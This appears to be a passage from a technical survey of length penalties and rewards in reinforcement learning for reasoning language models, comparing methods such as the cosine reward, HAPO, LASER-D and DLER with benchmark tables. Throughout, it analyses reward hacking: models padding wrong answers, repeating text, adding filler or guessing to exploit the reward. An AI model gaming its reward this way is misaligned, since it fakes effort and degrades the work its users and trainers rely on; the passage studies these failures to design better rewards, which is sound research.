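The second amount is always half the first. If the model usually succeeds, both are positive and the short response earns more. If it usually fails, both are negative and the longest response loses half as much. At a 20% success rate, the averages are −0.6 and −0.3, so the model gains 0.3 by writing extra text that doesn't improve its chance of being right.

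With the values in the main experiments, a short response earns 12p − 10 and one just below the limit earns p. The short response earns more only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. On nearly every question that is at all difficult for an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward therefore favors longer responses even when the extra length doesn't improve accuracy.

The next table applies those values to the two questions from the first section. Working for 8,000 tokens raises the chance of success from 5% to 15% on the hard question and from 25% to 28% on the four-option question.

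| What the model does | Hard question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at once | −9.40 | −7.00 |
| Writes 8,000 tokens of padding, then guesses | −3.82 | −2.72 |
| Works for 8,000 tokens | −3.27 | −2.55 |

Under the cosine reward, guessing immediately is by far the worst option on both questions, whereas it was the best option under a penalty on every attempt. But padding a guess to make it longer still gives about 90% of the benefit of real work on the hard question and 96% on the other.

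Yeo and colleagues also tried higher rewards for right answers, falling from 6 to 5 or from 10 to 9 as responses get longer, and left the values for wrong answers unchanged. The lower the reward for a right answer, the longer the model's responses became. They interpret this as "a kind of trained risk aversion", in which the two rewards determine how confident a model must be before answering has a positive expected value. If a short right answer earns 2 and a short wrong one earns −10, the model must be more than 83% confident. If they earn 10 and −10, it must be more than 50% confident.

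This account explains why an unsure model keeps writing, but it probably doesn't explain the differences between the settings. A positive expected value matters only if the model could get zero by doing something else, and its actual alternative is to write more. In all three settings, an answer near the limit earns 1 less than a short one if it is right and 10 more if it is wrong, so the break-even chance of being right is always 91%. The differences more likely come from the rescaling of advantages that most PPO software performs, which reduces the influence of the same length term when the rewards for right and wrong answers are further apart.

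### Repetition and the penalty for it

With enough training, the Llama model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The models trained by He and colleagues also padded their responses when length itself earned a reward. Yeo and colleagues counted the word "alternatively" as a sign that the model was trying another approach, and it became less common as training went on and the reasoning traces got longer.

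Their remedy was a penalty on repeated text. A program compares every run of 40 consecutive tokens in the response with the earlier ones. If a run has appeared before, each of its tokens receives −0.05. At the steepest point of the curve, padding a wrong answer with one more token improves its reward by about 0.0011. Repeating a 400-token passage therefore gains at most 0.44 and incurs a penalty of 20.

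PPO can give each token its own reward, and the penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than as one deduction at the end. A discount factor controls how much of a later reward reaches earlier tokens. With a factor of 0.99, a token 100 places before a repeated one receives 37% of that token's penalty, and one 500 places before receives less than 1%, so the penalty falls mainly on the repetition and the text that led into it. Accuracy improved and responses became shorter, but the best factor varied by benchmark. MATH-500 accuracy was 55.7% with no discounting, 58.0% at 0.999 and 57.8% at 0.99, while AIME 2024 accuracy was highest with no discounting.

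When the reward for the answer was discounted by a factor of 0.99, the model dropped any approach that did not quickly lead to an answer and moved on to another. Its MATH-500 accuracy was 47.9%, below the 50.4% it had before reinforcement learning, and its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 3.5% to 0.2%. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the last few tokens before the answer received much reward, so the earlier steps were rewarded too little. A model can therefore learn to abandon useful reasoning even when the reward favors long attempts.

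The penalty catches only word-for-word repetition, so a model could still pad with rephrased checks. The pressure to pad also remains. Yeo and colleagues noticed that this pressure was stronger when training accuracy was low, and that they then needed a stronger penalty to contain the repetition. This fits the 91% line, since a weaker model has more questions below it.

A later version of the reward limits how much padding can help. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), a very short wrong answer gets a reward of −1, the reward rises with length up to a target, and tokens beyond the target add nothing. The paper describes this as removing the incentive to pad, but a model can still raise its reward for a wrong answer by padding it to the target length.

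### GRPO-LEAD: the same penalty for every wrong answer

A developer could also punish all wrong answers equally, which gives the model no reason to pad them. Zhang and Zuo (2025) did this in *GRPO-LEAD* after noticing a side effect of rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. Average accuracy rose during training, but the share of questions the model got right in every attempt tended to fall. They argue that under a length limit, a guess might earn a reward and an unfinished response earns none, so the model learns to finish with less rigorous answers. A length reward speeds this up but doesn't cause it.

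In their reward, a right answer earns exp(−αz), where z is its length in standard deviations from the average right answer and α is 0.05. A wrong answer earns −1. For a success probability P, the expected reward is:

P · exp(−αz) − (1 − P), or about 2P − 1 for a right answer of average length

This is positive only if P is above 50%, which Zhang and Zuo call a deterrent against random guessing.

Under GRPO, however, the deterrent mostly disappears. Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 doubles both each reward's difference from the group's mean and the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. A guess still does better than an unfinished response if the program scores the unfinished one as wrong.

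The −1 doubles the gap between right and wrong answers but leaves the differences among right answers the same, so it halves the length term's pressure for brevity in groups with both right and wrong answers. This fits the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, where adding the −1 made responses longer.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1%, 6,990 | 29.2%, 7,113 |
| GRPO with length reward | 43.8%, 5,275 | 30.8%, 5,210 |
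| Plus extra weight on hard questions | 45.8%, 5,323 | 32.5%, 5,437 |
| Plus −1 for wrong answers | 47.0%, 6,104 | 34.5%, 6,308 |

Zhang and Zuo attribute the longer responses to a more cautious model that uses more tokens to be sure. Weaker pressure to be brief would also lengthen responses. The last step raised accuracy by 1.2 and 2.0 points, but chance could account for much of that, with 32 attempts at each of 30 problems.

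The same reward collapsed when Lee and colleagues tested it on a smaller model, but they trained for 1,200 steps, while Zhang and Zuo trained for about 200.

Zhang and Zuo compared their final 14-billion-parameter model with Light-R1-14B-DS, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model with a cosine-based length reward. On AIME 2025, Light-R1 scored 50.5% with 10,194 tokens, Zhang and Zuo's model scored 53.9% with 8,668, and the starting model scored 42.9% with 10,046. The two methods used different training questions and fine-tuning data, so the gap between them may have little to do with the rewards. But Light-R1 used slightly more tokens than the starting model, so the cosine reward does not necessarily shorten responses overall.

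### HAPO: no penalty for short wrong answers

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *HAPO*, object to punishing short wrong answers because such an attempt may be a step toward a shorter solution. Their method records the length h of the shortest right answer the model has given to each training question, much as ExpThink does. It then adds a length term to the usual 1 or 0 for correctness:

f = cos(min(πL/2h, π))

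f is positive for lengths below h, zero at h, and −1 at twice h or more. A right answer receives f, but never less than −0.7, so its total stays above any wrong answer's. A wrong answer receives f only when f is negative, so short wrong answers get zero and long ones lose up to a full point. The length term is zero until the model has solved the question once.

This removes the incentive to pad but brings back the incentive to guess. Suppose the shortest right answer to the hard question so far was 6,000 tokens long. An attempt of 8,000 tokens then earns 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong, for an average of −0.35. A bare guess earns nearly 2 if right and 0 if wrong, for an average of about 0.10. A lucky guess would also lower h to a few tokens, and since h never rises, every later worked solution would earn only 0.3 if right and −1 if wrong.

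The models did not collapse, though. Huang and colleagues trained for only five passes through 2,000 questions, which gave the models few chances to make a lucky guess on each. The table shows results for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7%, 2,066 | 79.2%, 6,449 | 29.4%, 14,615 |
| Correctness only | 84.4%, 1,381 | 82.2%, 4,939 | 31.2%, 10,701 |
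| HAPO | 79.1%, 661 | 81.1%, 2,978 | 26.6%, 8,171 |

HAPO scored about 5 points lower than training for correctness only on both the easiest and the hardest set, and 1 point lower in between. On DeepScaleR, a stronger model of the same size, it cut tokens on AIME 2024 by a third, but accuracy fell from 37.9% to 31.2%. These comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't show whether not penalizing short wrong answers helped.

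### Gazal-R1: a medical model

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) used the cosine reward to train a 32-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions. They had first tried a penalty on overlong responses. Average length fell from 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465, and some answers were poorly written or seemed to contain invented facts. Late in the run, length dropped sharply again.

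They replaced that penalty with the cosine reward and a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. Responses then grew gradually longer. Around step 526, the model began putting asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless filler, and its reasoning became inconsistent. It later recovered. This kind of instability has many possible causes, but a reward for longer wrong answers would also encourage filler, and the repetition penalty would miss filler that keeps changing.

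The final model scored higher than the version without reinforcement learning on three medical benchmarks, by 2.3, 2.0 and 0.2 points, and 0.4 points lower on a fourth, which mostly tests factual recall. Adly and colleagues don't separate the effect of the cosine reward from that of the rest of the training. They also warn that the model could reach the right option through faulty reasoning, since the answers are often easy to guess. The cosine reward can't prevent this, because a faulty argument that ends on the right option earns the same reward as a sound one of the same length.

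### HMPO: a cosine for right answers only

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, keep the cosine for right answers and drop the length term for wrong ones, in line with Lee and colleagues' warning. They set a budget b for each question, equal to the median length of the right attempts among ten. A right answer shorter than b earns:

r = min(1, cos(πL/2b) + 0.8)

Every other attempt earns zero, including right answers at or above the median. In practice the cosine is almost a step function, though the paper describes it as a smooth penalty. A right answer earns the full reward of 1 up to 87% of the median, 0.8 just below the median, and 0 at the median.

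The reward therefore gives at least half of the right answers the same score as wrong ones. If only one attempt is right, its length is the median, so it earns zero and the model learns nothing from the group. On a question that the model solves 10% of the time, exactly one attempt is right in 39% of groups. If two attempts are right and one is a lucky guess, the guess earns 1 and the worked solution earns zero.

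The results were still good, and the models were much larger than in most of these experiments. The table averages scores on two years of AIME and on benchmarks for science, code and instruction-following, though all the training questions were mathematical.

| Model | Before training | After HMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 82.8%, 23,065 | 82.8%, 12,447 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 86.2%, 16,863 | 85.5%, 9,698 |
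| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 88.2%, 13,880 | 88.1%, 11,187 |

These figures depend on stopping early. With the 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2025 held steady for 16 steps and dropped sharply after step 20, while responses kept getting shorter. Bian and colleagues saw a much larger loss when they also gave long right answers no reward. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding the length reward to the reward for correctness, so that a long right answer still earned 1. Average accuracy was lower, at 80.8%, but this was a single run. It was also compared at the same early step, before the main version's accuracy had begun to fall.

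*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on two small models Vollmer built alone, describes a related fault in his length reward. Once the model solved more than two-thirds of a group's attempts, long correct solutions received negative advantages, so training discouraged them. The same threshold arises if the shorter half of the right answers earn 1, the longer half earn 0.5 and wrong answers earn nothing. If a share p of the attempts is right, the group's mean reward is 0.75p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is above two-thirds. Vollmer fixed the problem with a one-line limit in the code. Under HMPO, long right answers earn zero, so they fall below the mean in every group where any attempt earns a reward.

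## Penalties that ease off on hard questions

A length penalty with one fixed weight lowers the reward for long solutions to hard questions. Several teams have tried to avoid this by weakening the penalty as the model's solve rate on a question falls. Estimating the solve rate takes little extra compute, because GRPO already needs 8 or 16 attempts at each question and the program only has to count the right ones. DDCA also scales its length term with the solve rate. The methods below relax either the penalty per token, the target length, or only the penalty on right answers.

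### Adaptive Length Penalty: a lower cost per token

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, multiply the cost of each token by the solve rate:

r = c − βL · max(s, 1/K)

Here s is the share of the K attempts that are right, and β is a small constant. The floor of 1/K keeps some penalty on questions that the model never solves. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it never solves.

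Group normalization removes most of that difference. The team set β to 0.0000001, so a 16,000-token attempt at a question the model always solves loses only 0.0016 points. In a group with both right and wrong answers, that is negligible next to the 1 point for a right answer. The penalty therefore acts mainly on questions the model always solves or always fails, where normalization cancels the weight. Without the floor, groups with no right answer would have no length penalty. The floor brings back the pressure toward short wrong answers that Lee and colleagues warn about, though the 100 steps of training may have been too few for a collapse to occur.

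The table shows accuracy and average tokens for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The test cut every response off at 4,096 tokens.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, untrained | 81%, 2,326 | 47%, 3,309 | 22%, 3,906 |
| DeepScaleR, adaptive penalty | 80%, 646 | 51%, 2,107 | 24%, 2,254 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model, untrained | 72%, 2,804 | 36%, 3,606 | 12%, 4,007 |
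| Distilled model, adaptive penalty | 81%, 862 | 51%, 2,107 | 25%, 3,331 |

DeepScaleR's responses shrank by 72% on MATH-500 and by 42% on AIME, the harder test, as intended. But the untrained models averaged close to 4,096 tokens on AIME, so the token limit must have cut off most of their responses before they reached an answer. The table therefore shows that the penalty helps when tokens are scarce, but not that accuracy on hard questions would hold up with a normal limit.

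Xiang and colleagues also divided the tokens a model spends on its hardest 30% of problems by those it spends on its easiest 30%. The ratio was 5.35 with their penalty and 2.41 for DeepScaleR without further training. It was 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward, which does not use the solve rate or any other estimate of difficulty, so the solve rate may have contributed little to the increase. The team did not train a comparison model with plain GRPO. Responses became about half as long and contained 66% fewer words associated with verification.

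### LASER-D: a target length for each level of difficulty

Liu and colleagues, who also trained the L1-Max models described earlier, give a right answer 1 point, plus 0.5 if the response is within a target length. A wrong answer earns −0.5 at any length. They call this method LASER when the target is fixed. In LASER-D, the target depends on the question's difficulty. A question is easy if at least six of eight attempts are right, medium if three to five are, and hard if fewer are.

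Every 20 steps or so, the program tests the current model on about 500 training questions and resets the three targets. Each target is the shortest length that should yield at least one complete, correct answer in the eight attempts. The calculation assumes the minimum number of correct answers for each level (six, three and one).

- On easy questions, one-sixth of responses must fit within the target.
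- On medium questions, one-third must fit.
- On hard questions, every response must fit.

The formula therefore sets the target for hard questions close to the 16,384-token limit, whatever the model does. Liu and colleagues observed targets near the limit throughout training, but they present this as the method adapting to difficulty. In practice, LASER-D has almost no length reward on hard questions and a demanding one on easy questions, with a minimum target that the developer sets.

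The table compares it with LASER and with plain truncation, which cuts every attempt off at 8,192 tokens and scores unfinished ones as wrong.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 83.9%, 5,042 | 28.9%, 15,956 |
| Truncation | 81.8%, 1,795 | 24.8%, 4,465 |
| LASER, target of 4,096 | 83.9%, 1,914 | 31.0%, 5,915 |
| LASER-D, minimum target of 4,096 | 84.2%, 1,872 | 34.2%, 5,750 |
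| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 92.6%, 4,017 | 53.1%, 13,414 |
| LASER | 92.2%, 2,317 | 54.4%, 6,320 |
| LASER-D | 92.2%, 1,836 | 58.3%, 5,379 |

Truncation did the most damage on AIME, where more than 75% of the untrained model's responses were over 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. LASER-D was more accurate than LASER on AIME, by 3.2 points for the smaller model (15 more right answers out of 480). With a target of 2,048 tokens, the gain on AIME was only 1.8 points, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 1.4 points lower than with LASER.

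The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 63% shorter on MATH-500 and 64% shorter on AIME, although the reward put almost no pressure on the model to shorten its responses to hard questions. As in Ling and colleagues' experiment, the model seems to have learned brevity on easy questions and carried it over to hard ones. The 16,384-token training limit would also have cut off many of the original AIME responses. Easing the penalty therefore did not keep the reasoning on hard questions long, though it may have kept it accurate.

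For a 32-billion-parameter model, the team tested only a variant, LASER-DE, which reduces the penalty for wrong answers that exceed the target length. Responses became about a third shorter, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 0.9 on AIME. The variant has the same weakness as the cosine reward, because padding a wrong answer past the target length raises its score.

### DLER: truncation with a different training algorithm

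Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argue in *DLER* that truncation is harmful because of the training algorithm. They give a right answer 1 point if it fits in 4,000 tokens and zero otherwise, and they make three changes to GRPO.

1. They divide advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's.
2. They raise the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. The old limit mostly affected rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning.
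3. They discard questions on which all 16 attempts earn the same reward and sample others to replace them.

Early in training, all 16 attempts earned zero reward on nearly half of the questions. Later, all 16 earned full reward on about 40%. When the team kept these questions, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the reward's 4,000-token threshold. The same reward and threshold led to a collapse in Wu and colleagues' runs on hard questions. DLER's stability supports their view that group normalization caused the collapse.

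After 450 steps, a second stage of 150 steps makes the limit depend on difficulty. The limit drops to 2,000 tokens for questions the model solves at least about half the time and stays at 4,000 for the rest.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 84.3%, 5,500 | 29.8%, 16,916 | 44.1%, 11,620 |
| DLER | 87.0%, 1,652 | 34.4%, 3,551 | 48.3%, 2,563 |
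| DLER with second stage | 86.7%, 1,484 | 34.4%, 2,888 | 48.7%, 2,109 |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 93.6%, 3,999 | 55.4%, 13,241 | 58.2%, 8,837 |
| DLER | 94.2%, 1,634 | 55.6%, 3,230 | 60.5%, 2,592 |
| DLER with second stage | 94.2%, 1,481 | 53.9%, 2,878 | 61.2%, 2,296 |

The first stage produced nearly all of the reduction in response length. The second stage tightened the limit only on easier questions, yet it shortened the smaller model's responses by 19% on AIME, the harder test, and by only 10% on MATH. The larger model lost 1.7 points on AIME, which is eight answers out of 480 and within the range of chance. No comparison run trained for 150 more steps at a fixed limit, so extra training alone might explain the shorter responses.

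Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a cosine reward, L1-Max's reward and LASER, using their modified algorithm each time. Changing the reward only traded accuracy against length. They conclude that the algorithm matters more than the form of the penalty.

After DLER, the 7-billion-parameter model solved AIME problems as often in a single attempt as before, but it did worse over repeated attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the original model found the right answer at least once on 83.3% of problems, and the DLER model on 75.2%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. Because the attempts were short and ran in parallel, this took 85 seconds instead of 221, but it used about four times as many tokens in total. The DLER model seems to have lost some of the less common approaches that occasionally solve a hard problem.

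### Apriel-Reasoner: a discount for right answers

ServiceNow's Apriel-Reasoner has 15 billion parameters and trained on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction-following and function calling. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, penalize only the last 2,000 tokens before a 16,000-token limit:

P = (14,000 − L)/2,000 for lengths above 14,000, and zero otherwise

r = c + λP

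λ is 1 for a wrong answer and the solve rate raised to a power γ for a right one. The team set γ to 1. An attempt that the limit cuts off always receives the full penalty.

With eight attempts per question, λ for right answers is 0.125 if the model solves the question once and 0.875 if it solves it seven times.

| Attempt | Fixed penalty | Solved 1 time in 8 | Solved 7 times in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
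| Right, up to 14,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, 15,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Wrong, up to 14,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 15,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Cut off at 16,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A long right answer to the hard question keeps nearly all its reward. But most attempts at a hard question are wrong, and those get the full length penalty. Suppose all eight attempts finish at 15,000 tokens. On the question solved once, the right answer loses 0.06 and the seven wrong ones lose 0.50 each, a total of 3.56. The total is the same on the question solved seven times, where the seven right answers lose 0.44 each and the wrong one loses 0.50. On hard questions, the scaling widens the reward gap between long right answers and long wrong ones, from 1.00 to 1.44 in this example.

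Sometimes it does not change the update at all, because the training algorithm, GSPO, normalizes rewards within each group, as GRPO does. If the only correct attempt takes 15,000 tokens and the seven wrong ones stay under 14,000, the correct one gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.94 or 0.50.

Pardinas and colleagues trained the same model with both versions of the penalty. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

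| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3%, 16,600 | 68.8%, 10,500 | 76.4%, 3,500 | 61.4%, 14,900 |
| Fixed penalty | 71.7%, 11,100 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 67.7%, 7,000 |
| Scaled by solve rate | 78.3%, 11,300 | 69.8%, 5,800 | 77.3%, 1,900 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

This is the cleanest comparison of a fixed and a difficulty-aware penalty in this section, since nothing else differs. The scaled version was more accurate on all four tests and used slightly more tokens. MMLU-Pro responses became less than half as long under the fixed penalty, even though few of them could have come near 14,000 tokens. Most of that shortening must therefore have another cause, such as plain reinforcement learning, which shortened responses in several earlier experiments.

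The team also sorted the 30 AIME problems by the fixed-penalty model's solve rate. On the six hardest, accuracy rose from 10% to 22%, and correct answers became about 1,500 tokens longer. On the 19 easiest, accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. The six hardest problems added only 2.4 points to overall accuracy and the five in the middle added 5.4, while the easiest lowered it slightly, for a net gain of 6.6 points. This fits He and colleagues' finding that length matters mainly for partly solvable questions. Pardinas and colleagues caution that so few problems can't give stable estimates. Sorting by the fixed-penalty model's solve rate also favors the other model on the problems ranked hardest, because the fixed-penalty model may have done badly on some of them by chance.

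Unlike the adaptive penalty in the first design, this one did not reduce checking. A language model classified 8.1% of the reasoning steps as verification after training, up from 5.3% before, and found fewer steps that repeated earlier results.

### Shortening only what the model has mastered

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, penalize length only when all eight attempts at a question are right, a condition ConciseR also used. Attempts up to the group's median length then keep their full reward of 1. Beyond the median, the reward falls linearly to zero for the longest attempt. The penalty counts the whole response, not only the thinking section.

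They trained MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, and made mastered questions 10% of each batch. The results depended on when they stopped.

| Training step | Reduction in length on AIME | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

So even a penalty that never applies to unsolved questions lowered accuracy on hard ones. When another version cut off responses to mastered questions at the target length instead of lowering their reward, training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. Responses grew longer on average, and many contained meaningless repetition. DLER also truncates responses and was stable, but its limit is fixed, and it discards groups in which every attempt earns full reward. Li's limit was based on the lengths of the model's own responses, so it could keep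 tightening as they got shorter.

Training with the softer penalty also collapsed if it went on long enough, whatever the model or the share of mastered questions. The model ended up giving wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning. Li and colleagues call this "advantage hacking" and argue that the model does better by failing a question briefly than by solving it and taking a length penalty. That is not true within a group, where one wrong answer among eight gets an advantage of −2.65. A more likely cause is that the median has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing for shorter answers to mastered questions, and the habit spreads to questions that need more reasoning. Once all eight attempts at a question fail, their rewards are equal, so training on that question no longer corrects the model.

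The team's remedy is to stop compression early and then train for accuracy alone. This restored accuracy, but the outputs also regained most of their lost length. After 15 steps of compression, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's outputs were 21% shorter. After two rounds of compression and recovery, the model was one point more accurate than at the start, but its outputs were only 3% shorter.

Compression also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a far larger model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active at a time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, its average trajectory fell from 105,000 tokens to 34,200, and its score fell from 72.1% to 70.3%.

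### Rewarding longer reasoning on questions the model sometimes fails

Some models use latent reasoning, in which they feed their internal state back in as the next input instead of writing words. The length of this reasoning is the number of such steps. In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to decide when to stop reasoning.

They first penalized each correct answer based on how its length compared with the average for correct answers. As in DDCA, these penalties sum to zero within a group, so shorter answers alone can't raise the group's total reward. The model still traded accuracy for brevity, probably because the update depends only on length when every answer is correct.

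They then reversed the sign on harder questions, so that longer right answers earned more if the solve rate was below a cutoff. They set the cutoff to 1, so a single wrong answer in the group was enough to turn the length penalty into a reward. The reward had a weight of 0.1 and the penalty 0.0001, though the penalty's small weight hardly matters in groups with only right answers, because it cancels.

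On grade-school problems, a model that had learned to use exactly six latent steps went from 8 reasoning tokens to 3.8, including two marker tokens, while its accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. A second model, which had learned to vary its length, went from 10.3 tokens to 3.9 and lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Neither model ever used more steps than its previous maximum. The reward for longer reasoning may have limited the damage, but it did not make the models think longer on difficult questions than they had before, which Ning and colleagues had hoped it would do.

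### The limits of solve rate as a measure

All these methods estimate a question's difficulty from the share of correct answers in a small group of attempts. With eight attempts, the standard error of that share can reach 18 percentage points, and with 16 it can reach 12.5. If a model solves a question half the time, LASER-D will class the question as easy in 14% of groups and hard in another 14%. The mastery condition is stricter, but a question that the model fails one time in ten will still often meet it. Averaging a question's results over several passes through the data would reduce the noise, but some of those results would come from older versions of the model.

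The estimate also comes from the model that the penalty is changing. If the model starts failing a question because its answers are too short, the penalty on that question weakens, which can slow further shortening. But a weaker penalty does not restore the lost reasoning, as the collapses in Li's experiment illustrate. An estimate made before training, from many attempts per question, would stay fixed, but it would miss questions that the model later learns to solve.

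Solve rate is also a poor measure of how many tokens a question needs. If a model always solves a question but takes 3,000 tokens, DLER's second stage would class the question as easy and set the limit at 2,000. All 16 attempts would then earn zero, and the program would discard the question. If one attempt happened to finish in time, it alone would earn a reward, whether it had found a shorter method or skipped a step. Hard limits also cause the opposite error. A question that needs 6,000 tokens looks unsolvable under a 4,000-token limit, and DLER then still gives it a limit of 4,000.

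A low solve rate is also ambiguous, because the model may need more tokens to reason or may be unable to solve the question at any length. Easing the penalty helps in the first case and wastes tokens in the second.

Finally, a lucky guess counts as a solution. On a question with four options, a model that only guesses gets at least three answers right in 32% of groups of eight attempts, enough for LASER-D to treat the question as medium and set a shorter target. On a true-or-false question, guessing alone would put about half of the groups in DLER's easy class. The model then gets a tighter limit on reasoning for a question it can't solve. The problem is smaller in open-ended mathematics, but even a 5% chance of guessing correctly puts at least one lucky answer in about a third of groups of eight.
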